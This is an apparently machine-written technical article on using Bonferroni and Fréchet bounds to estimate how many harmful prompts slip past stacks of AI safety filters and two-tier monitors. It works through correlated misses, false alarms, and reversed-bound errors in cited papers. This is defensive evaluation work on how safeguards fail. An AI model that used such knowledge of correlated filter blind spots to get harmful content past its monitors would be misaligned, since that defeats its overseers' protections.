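# Bonferroni bounds on the share of harmful prompts that slip past several safety filters

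## What slips past every filter, and what the evaluator sees

A company that offers an AI model to the public usually puts filters around it. A filter is any component that examines a prompt, or the exchange that follows, and decides whether to block it. Some filters match the text against a list of patterns. Others are language models that read the prompt and return a verdict, and a few filters read the internal activations of the model they protect. Deployers rarely rely on just one filter because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, if one misses a harmful prompt, another may catch it.

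A filter stack applies several filters to the same prompt, and any one of them can block it. A harmful prompt gets through only if every filter misses it. Safety depends on the share of harmful prompts that get through, but an evaluator may know only how each filter performs alone and how much each pair of filters overlaps. Bonferroni bounds, named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, are inequalities that turn such numbers into limits on how often several events happen together, whether or not the events are independent.

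### Catches, misses and overlaps

Every rate below is a share of one fixed population of harmful prompts, such as the contents of a test set. A filter catches a harmful prompt if it blocks it and misses it otherwise. The filter's miss rate is the share of the population that it misses, and its catch rate is one minus that. For a pair of filters, the miss overlap is the share that both miss. For the whole stack, the joint miss rate is the share that every filter misses. (Filters also block harmless prompts, and each added filter tends to block a few more. That cost is real, but it is a separate quantity.)

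The population has to stay fixed because a filter's miss rate depends on it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a layer of 174 pattern-matching rules that screens the actions an AI agent proposes. The layer missed 6.1% of the harmful actions in a collection that the rules' developers had written and used to patch the rules, and 52.9% of those in a collection from a domain the rules do not target.

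The evaluator also has to define "block", because some filters can send a case to a human reviewer instead of passing or stopping it. Yang scored those verdicts first as catches and then as misses, and the choice reversed five conclusions. Either convention is defensible, depending on whether there actually is a reviewer, but the evaluator has to apply the same one to every filter.

Now suppose that two filters, A and B, judge the same 1,000 harmful prompts, with these invented results:

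| | B catches | B misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A catches | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| A misses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Filter A has a miss rate of 10% and filter B has one of 6%. Their miss overlap is 20 prompts in 1,000, or 2%. Researchers who combine classifiers have an older term for miss overlap, the double-fault rate. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a paper on ensembles of language models, uses that term.

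The totals do not determine the overlap. With the same totals, the "both miss" cell could hold anything from 0, if the filters fail on entirely different prompts, to 60, if A misses everything that B misses. But once an evaluator knows the totals and any one of the four inner cells, the other three follow by subtraction. It therefore makes no difference whether a test report gives the overlap of the misses or the overlap of the catches:

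both miss = 1 − (catch rate of A) − (catch rate of B) + (both catch)

The formula starts with all the prompts and subtracts those that A catches and those that B catches. Prompts that both catch get subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once. With the numbers in the table, the formula gives 1 − 0.90 − 0.94 + 0.86 = 0.02.

Test reports describe pairs in other ways as well. Some give the disagreement rate, the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two filters fails, which is 12% here. Adding the two miss rates, subtracting the disagreement rate and halving the result gives 2% again. Others give the correlation ρ between the two filters' misses. Writing *a* and *b* for the miss rates, Alotaibi and Ahmed use the exact identity

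both miss = *ab* + ρ √(*a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*))

In the table, ρ is about 0.20. The product *ab* contributes 0.6 percentage points to the joint miss rate, and the correlation term contributes the other 1.4. An evaluator who already has both miss rates can use any one of the catch overlap, the disagreement rate and the correlation to calculate the other two.

These conversions hold only if both filters were tested on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn about experiments in which an attacker tailors a separate prompt to each filter. The results look like an overlap, but the prompt that got past filter A was never tested on filter B.

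### The argument for stacking

Engineers call the practice of layering protections defence in depth, and it is much older than AI. The usual picture is a stack of slices of Swiss cheese: every slice has holes, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. Applied to filters and written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A harmful prompt gets through only if every filter in the stack misses it.
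2. Each filter misses only a small share of harmful prompts.
3. The filters' errors are independent, so a miss by some of the filters does not change the chance that another one misses.
4. Therefore the joint miss rate is the filters' miss rates multiplied together.

A harmful prompt gets through a stack of filters only if every filter misses it. An evaluator can measure each filter's miss rate, but the filters may not miss independently of one another.

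For the two filters in the table, the share of prompts that both miss always equals A's miss rate times the share of *A's misses* that B also misses. The independence premise adds the assumption that B does as well on the prompts A missed as on the whole population. In the table, B misses 6% of all prompts but 20% of those A let through (20 of 100). The actual overlap is therefore more than three times the independence product (the miss rates multiplied together), which is 0.6%.

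The miss rate that matters for a third filter is its rate on the prompts that both A and B missed, and for each later filter it is the rate on the prompts that all earlier filters missed. The product of the filters' overall miss rates is right in general only if the filters are mutually independent, meaning that the miss rates multiply for every group of filters of any size.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control architecture for generative AI, calls mutual independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure fail together. Without independence, Eslamimehr's general bound guarantees only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the lowest miss rate in the stack. For the two filters in the table, that limit is 6%, the miss rate of B alone.

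A second filter still helps whenever it blocks anything that the first lets through, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out. Adding B to A in the table cuts the share of prompts that get through from 10% to 2%, which is a large gain, but it would be a mistake to report the remaining share as 0.6%.

### How safety researchers use the argument

The argument often appears without numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its update on technical safeguards, explains layering with a Swiss cheese diagram and the remark that "if one safeguard fails the others may still succeed". This is hard to dispute because it doesn't specify how often the others would succeed.

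Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, quantify the case for defence in depth and then question it. They note that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth in its plans against misuse and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. They compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, which is worse than with the single technique.

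Dung and Mai study methods for training and overseeing AI systems, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, rather than prompt filters. They compare seven such methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many of these conditions but also differ noticeably. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure failure rates. Filters are an easier case, because an evaluator can run them on harmful prompts and count how many get through.

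They argue that research on layered defences should often favour a technique that fails more often by itself over one whose failures coincide with those of the other layers. The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose a deployer who already runs filter A can add either filter B, which misses 6% of harmful prompts, or filter C, which misses 15% but does so independently of A. A and B together let through 2%. A misses 10%, so A and C together let through 10% of 15%, or 1.5%, which makes C the better addition despite its higher miss rate.

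Other writers multiply the layers' miss rates and then list exceptions. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with illustrative rates, in which the model itself refuses 60% of a certain kind of attack, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. If the layers are independent, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of the attacks get through. They then explain why the layers may not be independent. A judge model from the same family as the model it checks tends to be fooled by the same input, and if the input filter cannot parse Telugu written in another script, the output filter probably cannot either. They still defend the multiplication as a starting point because it shows which attacks only one layer can stop. That seems right for designing a stack, but it is a weaker reason for quoting the product as the stack's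 miss rate.

*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, also begins from independent layers. It then warns that three of its layers depend on similar judgments about meaning, so that an attack which evades one may evade the others. To allow for this it replaces the product with a compromise between two extremes:

(independence product)^(1 − ρ) × (miss rate of the worst layer)^ρ

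Here ρ runs from 0 for full independence to 1 for complete correlation. It is different from the statistical correlation in the identity above. The paper calls the formula a heuristic, and the accuracy of its result depends on the choice of ρ.

Yang found that two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

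### When only single and pairwise numbers exist

An evaluator who has a record of every filter's verdict on every prompt can find the joint miss rate in that test set without bounds, by counting the prompts that all the filters missed and dividing by the total. Pass-or-block verdicts are enough for this, but measuring a very low rate well takes many prompts.

Often nobody has such a record, partly because the filters come from different suppliers. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies security systems built in stages, where one component classifies network traffic and another identifies the attack. In the systems Li describes, the stages come from different vendors or release cycles, each stage has its own certificate, and nobody can recalibrate the whole system. A buyer of content filters can be in the same position. Each vendor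 supplies a catch rate, and the buyer may test some products side by side, but no one runs all five on the same prompts.

Teams also tend to test filters two at a time when they build a stack gradually. A team considering a new filter wants to know how much it adds to one already in place, so it compares those two. After several rounds, the team has results for every pair but none for larger groups. Many of the standard statistics also describe pairs, which encourages this habit. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* extends the double-fault rate to larger ensembles by averaging over the pairs, so one figure for a group of five models can be an average of ten pairwise figures.

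In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for AI evaluation results and report finding 31 different formats across more than 22,000 models. They observe that evaluators often reduce results to aggregate scores in a table, and that standardised data on individual examples are rare. Their own format allows such data but doesn't require them. Without each filter's verdicts on individual prompts, an evaluator can't calculate from the summary how many prompts slipped past every filter.

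Li proves the general result that, for three or more stages, exact pairwise overlaps do not determine the overall risk. Li's systems fail if *any* stage fails, whereas a filter stack fails only if *all* the filters miss. The theorem still applies to filters once "catches" replaces "fails", because a prompt gets past the stack exactly when no filter catches it, and pairwise catch overlaps carry the same information as pairwise miss overlaps.

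### Five filters at 10%

For example, a stack might have five filters that each miss 10% of a fixed population of harmful prompts, with 1% missed by both filters in every pair. An evaluator who received catch rates instead would see that each filter catches 90% of the prompts and that, for each of the ten pairs, both filters catch 81%. These figures imply the same pairwise miss rate, since 1 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.81 = 0.01.

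On this evidence, the five filters look independent. Each misses 10% of harmful prompts, so independence predicts that any two will both miss 1%. All ten pairs show exactly that, so the correlation within every pair is zero. These pairwise results don't establish that all five filters are jointly independent. If they were, all five would miss the same prompt with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%. In a population of a million harmful prompts, each filter would then miss 100,000, each pair 10,000, and all five together 10.

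The *CivicShield* heuristic shows how much the result depends on that last step. With its ρ set to 0.5, halfway between the extremes, the same five filters would let through 0.1%, or 1,000 of the million prompts. The single and pairwise numbers don't determine ρ.

Each of the five filters either catches or misses a prompt, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of verdicts. A full description of the stack gives the share of prompts with each pattern, and the joint miss rate is the share with five misses. The evaluator has 16 equations for these 32 shares: five miss rates, ten pairwise miss overlaps, and the requirement that the shares add up to one. That leaves 16 of the shares free to vary, as long as no share is negative.

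## What a truncated inclusion–exclusion sum guarantees

An evaluator who has only single and pairwise results for five filters needs 16 more numbers to calculate the exact joint miss rate with the inclusion–exclusion formula. These are the shares of prompts that every filter catches in each of the ten groups of three, each of the five groups of four, and the full set of five. The formula takes its terms in order of group size, so the evaluator can start the calculation with the available results and stop after the pairwise terms.

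The Bonferroni inequalities guarantee that a truncated inclusion–exclusion sum can err in only one direction, which depends on where the sum stops. For a stack of good filters, the sum is usually too far off to usefully bound the share of harmful prompts that get through. The inequalities work well for false alarms, and for monitors that block only if two stages agree, because the relevant events are rare in those cases.

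### The full formula

The two-filter formula subtracts the catch rates from 1 and adds back the catch overlap. With three filters this recipe goes wrong on any prompt that all three catch. It subtracts the prompt three times and adds it back three times, once for each pair, so the prompt still counts as if every filter had missed it. One more subtraction corrects this:

joint miss rate = 1 − S1 + S2 − S3

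Here S1 is the sum of the filters' catch rates. S2 is the sum, over all pairs of filters, of the share of prompts that both catch, and S3 is the corresponding sum over all groups of three. With more filters, the formula continues with alternating signs up to the share that every filter catches. Textbooks usually state the formula for the opposite event, that at least one filter catches the prompt, which has probability S1 − S2 + S3 − ⋯. Cheng, in *A Unified Approach to Jordan's Formula, Inclusion-exclusion Principle and Bonferroni Inequalities*, traces the idea to Abraham de Moivre in 1718.

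### Counting one prompt at a time

If K filters catch a prompt, that prompt counts K times towards S1, once for each filter, and K(K − 1)/2 times towards S2, once for each pair. In general, it counts C(K, j) times towards Sj, where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j filters from the K. Sj is therefore the average of C(K, j) over all prompts.

The table applies the formula to one prompt and a stack of five filters. Each column gives the prompt's contribution if the calculation stops at that column.

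| K | 1 | − S1 | + S2 | − S3 | + S4 | − S5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −4 | 6 | −4 | 1 | 0 |

A prompt that every filter misses correctly contributes 1 in every column. A prompt that at least one filter catches should contribute 0, but its contribution alternates between positive and negative before reaching 0 by the last column.

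To see why the signs always alternate, let F be one filter that catches the prompt. Every group of filters that all catch the prompt but doesn't include F can be paired with the same group plus F. The empty group, which accounts for the 1 at the start of the formula, is paired with the group containing only F. The two groups in each pair differ in size by one, so they enter the formula with opposite signs and cancel.

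If the calculation stops after groups of size m, the groups of exactly m filters without F have no partners, because their partners would have m + 1 members. There are C(K − 1, m) of these unpaired groups, and each has a plus sign if m is even and a minus sign if m is odd.

Averaging over all prompts then gives the exact error:

truncated sum after Sm = joint miss rate ± average of C(K − 1, m)

The sign is plus for even m and minus for odd m, and prompts with K = 0 count as zero in the average. Since C(K − 1, m) is never negative for the other prompts, stopping after an even number of sums can only overstate the joint miss rate, and stopping after an odd number can only understate it. For an evaluator with single and pairwise results, this means

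1 − S1 ≤ joint miss rate ≤ 1 − S1 + S2

The argument assumes nothing about how the filters' errors are related, so these limits hold under any correlation. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) proves the inequalities from the same kind of count and gives the error term in a more general form, for the probability that at least r events occur. Bonferroni published his work on the inequalities in 1936. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bonferroni inequalities*, they are named after him because he used them extensively in statistics, but versions of them go back to the eighteenth century.

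### Why better filters make the upper bound worse

With m = 2, the upper bound exceeds the true joint miss rate by the sum of (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 over the prompts that at least one filter catches, divided by the total number of prompts. Here K is the number of filters that catch a given prompt. A prompt adds nothing to the sum if one or two filters catch it, 1 if three do, 3 if four do and 6 if five do.

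Cheng proves that a sum truncated after the k-way intersections is exact only if no outcome belongs to more than k events. The bound 1 − S1 + S2 stops at pairs, so it is exact only if no three filters catch the same prompt, and there is little reason to want that from a stack.

With three filters, the excess is simply the share of prompts that all three catch. The upper bound is then the share that all three miss plus the share that all three catch. In other words, it is how often the three filters agree. It would come out the same if every catch became a miss and every miss a catch, as these figures for three mutually independent filters with equal catch rates illustrate:

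| Catch rate of each filter | Lower bound, 1 − S1 | Joint miss rate | Upper bound, 1 − S1 + S2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 70% | 72.9% | 73% |
| 30% | 10% | 34.3% | 37% |
| 50% | −50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 70% | −110% | 2.7% | 37% |
| 90% | −170% | 0.1% | 73% |
| 99% | −197% | 0.0001% | 97% |

The bounds are tight when each filter catches few harmful prompts. As each filter's catch rate rises from 50% to 99%, the share of harmful prompts that all the filters miss falls almost to zero, but the upper bound on that share rises from 25% to 97%. The upper bound is the same for three filters that each catch 90% of harmful prompts as for three that each catch 10%.

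The same arithmetic applies to published figures on fabricated citations. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether a citation exists, includes a method that looks for each citation in three sources. The method detects 83.5% of fabricated citations if one failed lookup is enough to flag a citation, 41.7% if at least two must fail, and 25.1% if all three must fail. If each source either confirms a citation or doesn't, these rates imply that S1 is 150.3% and S2 is 91.9%.

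The upper bound on the share of fabrications that all three sources let through is therefore 41.6%. The actual share is 16.5%, and the difference is the 25.1% that all three sources catch. The bound is this good because the sources catch only about 50% of fabrications on average.

### Five good filters

In the running example, each of the five filters catches 90% of harmful prompts and each pair shares 81%. Suppose for the moment that the filters really are mutually independent. Then every term of the formula is known:

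| Stop after | Size of the new term | Truncated sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 4.5 | −3.5 |
| S2 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| S3 | 7.29 | −2.69 |
| S4 | 3.2805 | 0.5905 |
| S5 | 0.59049 | 0.00001 |

Only the last line is informative. A joint miss rate has to lie between 0 and 1, so the limits of −3.5 and 4.6 rule out nothing. Even results for every group of four filters would only lower the upper limit to 59%, although any single filter already guarantees an upper limit of 10%.

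The first two lines don't depend on the independence assumption, because S1 and S2 are computed directly from the measured rates. Every stack with these single and pairwise rates gets the same useless pair of limits, whatever its joint miss rate.

The error term accounts for the 4.6. Under mutual independence, all five filters catch 59% of the prompts, which contribute 3.54 to the excess at a weight of 6. Exactly four filters catch another 33%, which contribute 0.98 at a weight of 3. The 7% that exactly three filters catch contribute the remaining 0.07. Almost the entire bound therefore comes from prompts that at least three filters caught.

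Raising each filter's catch rate to 99% would increase the upper bound to 5.85, and five perfect filters would bring it to 6. For five independent filters with equal catch rates, the upper bound is below 1 only if each filter catches less than half of the harmful prompts, and the lower bound is above zero only if each catches less than a fifth.

Since good filters rarely miss, it may seem better to apply the formula to misses. The sums do become much smaller. The five miss rates add up to 50% and the ten miss overlaps to 10%, so the first two truncated sums are 50% and 40%. But those are limits on the share of prompts that *at least one* filter misses, which is about 41% if the filters are mutually independent. The joint miss rate is the last term in that series, the share that all five miss, and the early terms stop well short of it. (The pairwise numbers do support much better bounds than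 460%, if one combines them differently. Any single pair's miss overlap already caps the joint miss rate at 1%.)

### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when a filter flags a benign prompt. A stack blocks a benign prompt whenever at least one filter raises a false alarm. If S1 and S2 now stand for sums over false alarms, the inequalities give

S1 − S2 ≤ share of benign prompts blocked ≤ S1

Suppose that each of five filters flags 1% of benign prompts and that each of the ten pairs overlaps on 0.2% of benign prompts. Then S1 is 5% and S2 is 2%, so the stack blocks between 3% and 5% of benign prompts. This range requires no further assumption about how the false alarms are related. If the filters were pairwise independent, each overlap would be 0.01% and the limits would be 4.9% and 5%.

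The lower limit of 3% is attainable, since the stack would block exactly that share of benign prompts if none set off more than two filters. The upper limit isn't quite attainable because S1 alone ignores the overlaps, but it guarantees that a deployer who can tolerate blocking 5% of benign prompts won't exceed that share.

The formula is the same as before, but K is now the number of filters that flag a benign prompt. K is zero for nearly all benign prompts and rarely above two, so the error terms, which grow with K, stay small. They are larger when K counts the good filters that catch a harmful prompt, because K is then close to its maximum on nearly every prompt.

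Even when failures are rare, S1 − S2 can be a poor lower bound. Li gives the example of stages that all fail on exactly the same inputs. If three filters all flag the same 1% of benign prompts, the stack blocks 1%, but S1 − S2 is 3% minus 3%, or zero. With five such filters, it is 5% minus 10%, or −5%.

Li also works out when this happens under partial correlation. The calculation divides a total error budget of 10% equally among the stages and gives every pair a correlation of 0.298, the average that Li measured in a two-stage intrusion detector. S1 − S2 then stays above zero for up to seven stages, but not for eight. As the error budget shrinks, the number of stages at which S1 − S2 reaches zero approaches 1 + 2/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Strongly correlated false alarms can therefore make the lower limit useless, however rare they are.

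False alarms aren't always rare either. In *HALLMARK*, flagging a citation after a single failed lookup also flags 72.9% of the genuine citations. Working backwards from the three false-alarm rates, as before, gives an S1 of 97.9% and an S2 of 29.9%. The Bonferroni limits are therefore 68.0% and 97.9%. This range is too wide to help much, though the lower limit happens to be fairly close to the actual 72.9%.

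### Monitors in which both stages must flag

When false alarms are this common, a developer may want the filters to agree. In *HALLMARK*, requiring all three lookups to fail cuts the false-alarm rate from 72.9% to 4.9%, but it also cuts detection from 83.5% to 25.1%.

Saving compute is another reason to use several stages. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find content in a sensitive domain such as biology, then has a slower reasoning model review only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

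OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. In the first tier, topical classifiers check whether the content concerns one of those areas, and a flag from any of them sends it to the second tier. There, a reasoning model blocks the response if it judges it to be high-risk. The monitor fails to block a harmful response if either tier misses it, so its miss rate is the probability of at least one miss, which is low when both tiers are good.

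OpenAI tested the two tiers together, which measures the monitor's overall performance directly. VentureBeat reported separate rates for an older product, the ChatGPT agent of July 2025. The agent's topical classifier had a recall (catch rate) of 96% on biology-related content, and its reasoning monitor had a recall of 84% on weaponization content.

These figures refer to different kinds of content, so combining them requires assuming, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier also catches 96% of weaponization content. On that assumption, the tiers miss 4% and 16%. The share missed by at least one tier is then at most 20%, the sum of the two, and at least 16%, the weaker tier's own miss rate. The monitor's recall is therefore between 80% and 84% whatever the correlation, and would be 80.6% if the misses were independent. If the overlap between the misses were known, S1 − S2 would give the combined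 miss rate exactly, because there are only two events.

Now suppose the same two components formed a stack, so that a flag from either one blocked the prompt. Their joint miss rate could be anything from 0 to 4%. It would be 0.64% if their misses were independent, so correlation could make the true rate more than six times that figure.

Real systems mix the two arrangements. In the GPT-6 Astra monitor, the topical classifiers form a stack within the first tier, because any one of them can escalate the content. The monitor and the model's own refusals form another stack, because a harmful request succeeds only if the model complies and the monitor fails to block the response. An evaluator has to work out for each part whether one miss is enough for failure or every component has to miss.

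This can go wrong in code as well as on paper. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) compares two ways of combining a cheap first check with a more expensive audit. One sends flagged requests to the audit and requires both to flag. The other sends unflagged requests to the audit and accepts a flag from either. An earlier implementation had combined the costs of the first arrangement with the decisions of the second. It also calculated a catch rate without the audit's predictions, and this rate could be negative. The paper concludes that such results can't identify the detection rate of a system in which both checks must flag.

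### Why overlap helps one arrangement and harms the other

The two arrangements reverse the roles of "every" and "at least one":

| | A harmful prompt gets through if | The system blocks a benign prompt if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any filter can block (a stack) | every filter misses it | at least one filter flags it |
| Both stages must flag | at least one stage misses it | both stages flag it |

For two filters, the share of harmful prompts that at least one misses plus the share that both miss equals the sum of the two miss rates. If those miss rates stay fixed, each percentage-point increase in the share that both miss raises the miss rate of a stack, where either filter can block a prompt, by one point. It lowers the miss rate of a system in which both must flag a prompt by the same amount.

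Li illustrates this with two stages that each fail 5% of the time. If they are independent, at least one fails 9.75% of the time and both fail 0.25% of the time. At a correlation of 0.298, the chance that at least one fails drops to 8.33%, while the chance that both fail rises to 1.67%, nearly seven times as high. The correlation comes from Li's intrusion-detection experiments, but the comparison with a redundant system, which fails only when both stages fail, is a calculation, and Li didn't test such a system.

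If each component's error rate is fixed, so is the total number of errors, and overlap concentrates those errors on fewer prompts. This is good if a single error is enough to cause a failure, but bad if failure requires every component to err on the same prompt.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms, with the roles swapped. *Agentic Security* (2026), which reviews AI tools for penetration testing, notes that when two stages must both fire, their false-positive rates multiply only if the stages err independently. If the second stage always repeats the first stage's mistakes, adding it does not lower the false-positive rate.

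The ideal pair of stages for such a monitor would therefore miss the same harmful prompts but raise false alarms on different benign ones. In a stack, the ideal layers would instead miss different harmful prompts and raise false alarms on the same benign ones. A developer would probably struggle to achieve either in full, because making two components more alike is likely to increase both kinds of overlap. OpenAI says it trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers to decorrelate the safeguards. That is the right aim for reducing misses across those two layers, because a harmful request has to get past both.

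Li proves a result called dependence duality for more than two components. If failures are positively associated, the chance that at least one component fails is no higher than under mutual independence, and the chance that all of them fail is no lower.

Association is a strong condition. It requires a covariance of zero or more between any two quantities that never decrease when another component fails. One such pair is the total number of failures and whether the first three components have all failed.

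An evaluator who finds that every pair of filters has positively correlated misses can't conclude that the independence product understates the joint miss rate, although that may well be the more likely case. Li constructs two distributions for three components that each fail half the time. In each distribution, every pair fails together 27% of the time, compared with 25% under independence. All three components fail together 4% of the time in one distribution and 27% in the other, compared with 12.5% under mutual independence.

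### Getting the direction wrong

The Bonferroni inequalities are easy to reverse by accident. Li states that, for a system that fails if any stage fails, stopping after an odd number of sums gives an upper bound on the chance of failure, and stopping after an even number gives a lower bound. With three or more stages, S1 − S2 is therefore a lower bound, and a developer who treats it as an upper bound will be too optimistic about the risk.

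The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry swaps the odd and even sums in its basic inequality for "at least one event", although the more general version that follows is correct. For two tosses of a fair coin, S1, the sum of the two chances of heads, is 1, but the chance of at least one head is 3/4, so S1 can't be a lower bound.

A similar check shows that a number in the paper by Adler and colleagues is wrong. Their worked example has six events with probabilities from 0.19 to 0.24, and the probability of each pair or triple occurring together is the product of the individual probabilities, as it would be under independence. Their table gives 0.7871 as a lower bound on the chance that at least one event occurs. But six mutually independent events fit all the inputs, and their exact chance is 0.7663, which is below that bound. The theorem behind the entry appears to be sound and gives about 0.70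 for the same inputs, so the mistake is probably in the arithmetic.

A more consequential error appears in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which proposes dividing the task of certifying an AI agent's safety among three layers. One checks the agent's plan against the user's intentions and the applicable rules, another checks whether the agent may act in its environment, and the third controls the execution. The system counts as unsafe if any layer fails.

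Their example is a robot in a care home, with illustrative failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% for the three layers. They assume that both layers in each pair fail together 2% of the time and that all three fail together 0.4% of the time. From these inputs they calculate:

| What they calculate | Value | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − S1 | 0.770 | a lower bound on safety |
| 1 − S1 + S2 | 0.830 | labelled a lower bound, but really an upper bound |
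| 1 − S1 + S2 − S3 | 0.826 | the exact probability of safety |

The supposed lower bound of 0.830 is higher than the exact value of 0.826 in the same table. The difference is the 0.004 for failures of all three layers, just as the error term predicts. (The table also has a second "exact" value, 0.857, but it comes from different illustrative inputs. Those imply that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%.)

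People may make this mistake for two reasons. First, 1 − S1 + S2 is exact when there are only two layers, so it is safe to use in that case. Second, the same expression is a cautious limit for a stack of filters. There the events are catches, so "no event" means a harmful prompt slips past every filter, and the evaluator wants an upper limit on how often that happens. For the care robot, the events are failures and "no event" is the good outcome, so an upper limit on it offers no assurance.

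An error of 0.4 percentage points hardly matters in an illustration, but the same formula can be off by much more. With the same three failure rates, each pair of layers could fail together 5% of the time. The first layer fails only 5% of the time in total, so whenever it fails, both other layers must fail too. The formula then gives a "lower bound" of 92%, but the system is safe only 87% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues state that the bound remains valid for pairwise rates up to 7.7%, but a pair that includes the first layer can't fail together more than 5% of the time.

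The paper does warn against relying on this bound, but its reasoning is backwards. It argues that as pairwise failures become more common, the bound looks better while the true risk increases. In its example, the true risk falls if each layer's failure rate stays fixed. The risk is 17.4% when the pairwise rates are 2%, and at most 17% when they are 3%, however often all three layers fail together. The warning would make sense if the layers overlapped more because each failed more often, but then S1 would rise too.

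The inputs support a better guarantee than 77%. Adding back the overlaps of all three pairs is a mistake, but adding back only two gives a valid lower bound of 81%.

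## The tightest bounds that pairwise overlaps allow

A harmful prompt that gets past a whole stack also gets past every pair of filters in it, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest miss overlap of any pair. In the running example, five filters each miss 10% of harmful prompts and every pair has a miss overlap of 1%, which makes this upper bound 1%. The truncated sum 1 − S1 + S2 gave an upper bound of 460% from the same measurements.

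A bound is sharp if some joint distribution consistent with the observed numbers attains it, so it can't be improved without new information. With three filters, short formulas give the sharp lower and upper bounds. With four or more, solving a linear program gives both, and several published formulas approximate them with less computation.

### What single rates guarantee

An evaluator who has no overlaps at all can still use the Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

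1 − S1 ≤ joint miss rate ≤ smallest miss rate in the stack

S1 is again the sum of the catch rates. The floor is the first Bonferroni limit, or zero if that limit is negative. The ceiling is the general bound that Eslamimehr gives.

Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) note in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information* that both bounds are the best possible when only each filter's own catch rate is known. The joint miss rate reaches the ceiling if the other filters also miss every prompt the best filter misses. It reaches the floor if no two filters catch the same prompt or, when the catch rates add up to more than 100%, if the filters together catch every prompt.

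For the five filters, the Fréchet range is 0 to 10%. The floor is rarely useful, because it is above zero only if the catch rates add up to less than 100%. The ceiling, which is the best filter's miss rate, is useful, but the smallest pairwise overlap is always at least as tight an upper bound, because the best filter's overlap with any other filter can't exceed that miss rate.

### Three filters and eight cells

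Suppose that three filters have miss rates m1, m2 and m3, and that m12, m13 and m23 are their miss overlaps. Each prompt falls into one of eight cells, depending on which filters miss it. If t is the joint miss rate, the measured numbers determine the other seven cells in terms of t:

| Filters that miss the prompt | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | t |
| 1 and 2 only | m12 − t |
| 1 and 3 only | m13 − t |
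| 2 and 3 only | m23 − t |
| 1 only | m1 − m12 − m13 + t |
| 2 only | m2 − m12 − m23 + t |
| 3 only | m3 − m13 − m23 + t |
| none | 1 − m1 − m2 − m3 + m12 + m13 + m23 − t |

The "1 only" row, for example, starts with all the prompts that filter 1 misses, then subtracts those that filter 2 also misses and those that filter 3 also misses. Prompts that all three filters miss are subtracted twice, so the row adds them back once.

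No cell can hold a negative share of prompts. The cells in which t has a plus sign stop it from being too small, and those in which it has a minus sign stop it from being too large:

floor = the largest of 0, m12 + m13 − m1, m12 + m23 − m2, m13 + m23 − m3

ceiling = the smallest of m12, m13, m23, 1 − m1 − m2 − m3 + m12 + m13 + m23

Li derives these limits in the same way. They are sharp because any t between them gives eight non-negative shares that add up to one, and such shares fully describe a possible stack. The two distributions Li constructed, with rates of 50% and overlaps of 27%, are at opposite ends of the range, which has a floor of 27% + 27% − 50% = 4% and a ceiling of 27%.

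Evaluators can also use the formulas to detect some faulty data. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of prompts, and a buyer has collected overlaps of 9% for filters 1 and 2, 9% for filters 1 and 3, and 5% for filters 2 and 3. The floor on the share that all three miss is 8% and the ceiling is 5%, so no set of filters can have these rates. The figures most likely come from different sets of prompts. Anyone who combines overlaps from several reports should check for this before calculating anything else.

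### When the Bonferroni bound is the binding one

The last expression in the ceiling is the Bonferroni bound 1 − S1 + S2, written with misses instead of catches. With three filters, the two versions are the same because both equal the share of prompts on which all three agree.

This Bonferroni bound is the lowest of the four only if the filters are weak. If filters 1 and 2 have the smallest overlap, m12, the bound is below m12 only when the share of filter 3's catches that filter 1 misses and the share that filter 2 misses add up to more than 100%. At least one of the two must therefore miss more than half of what filter 3 catches.

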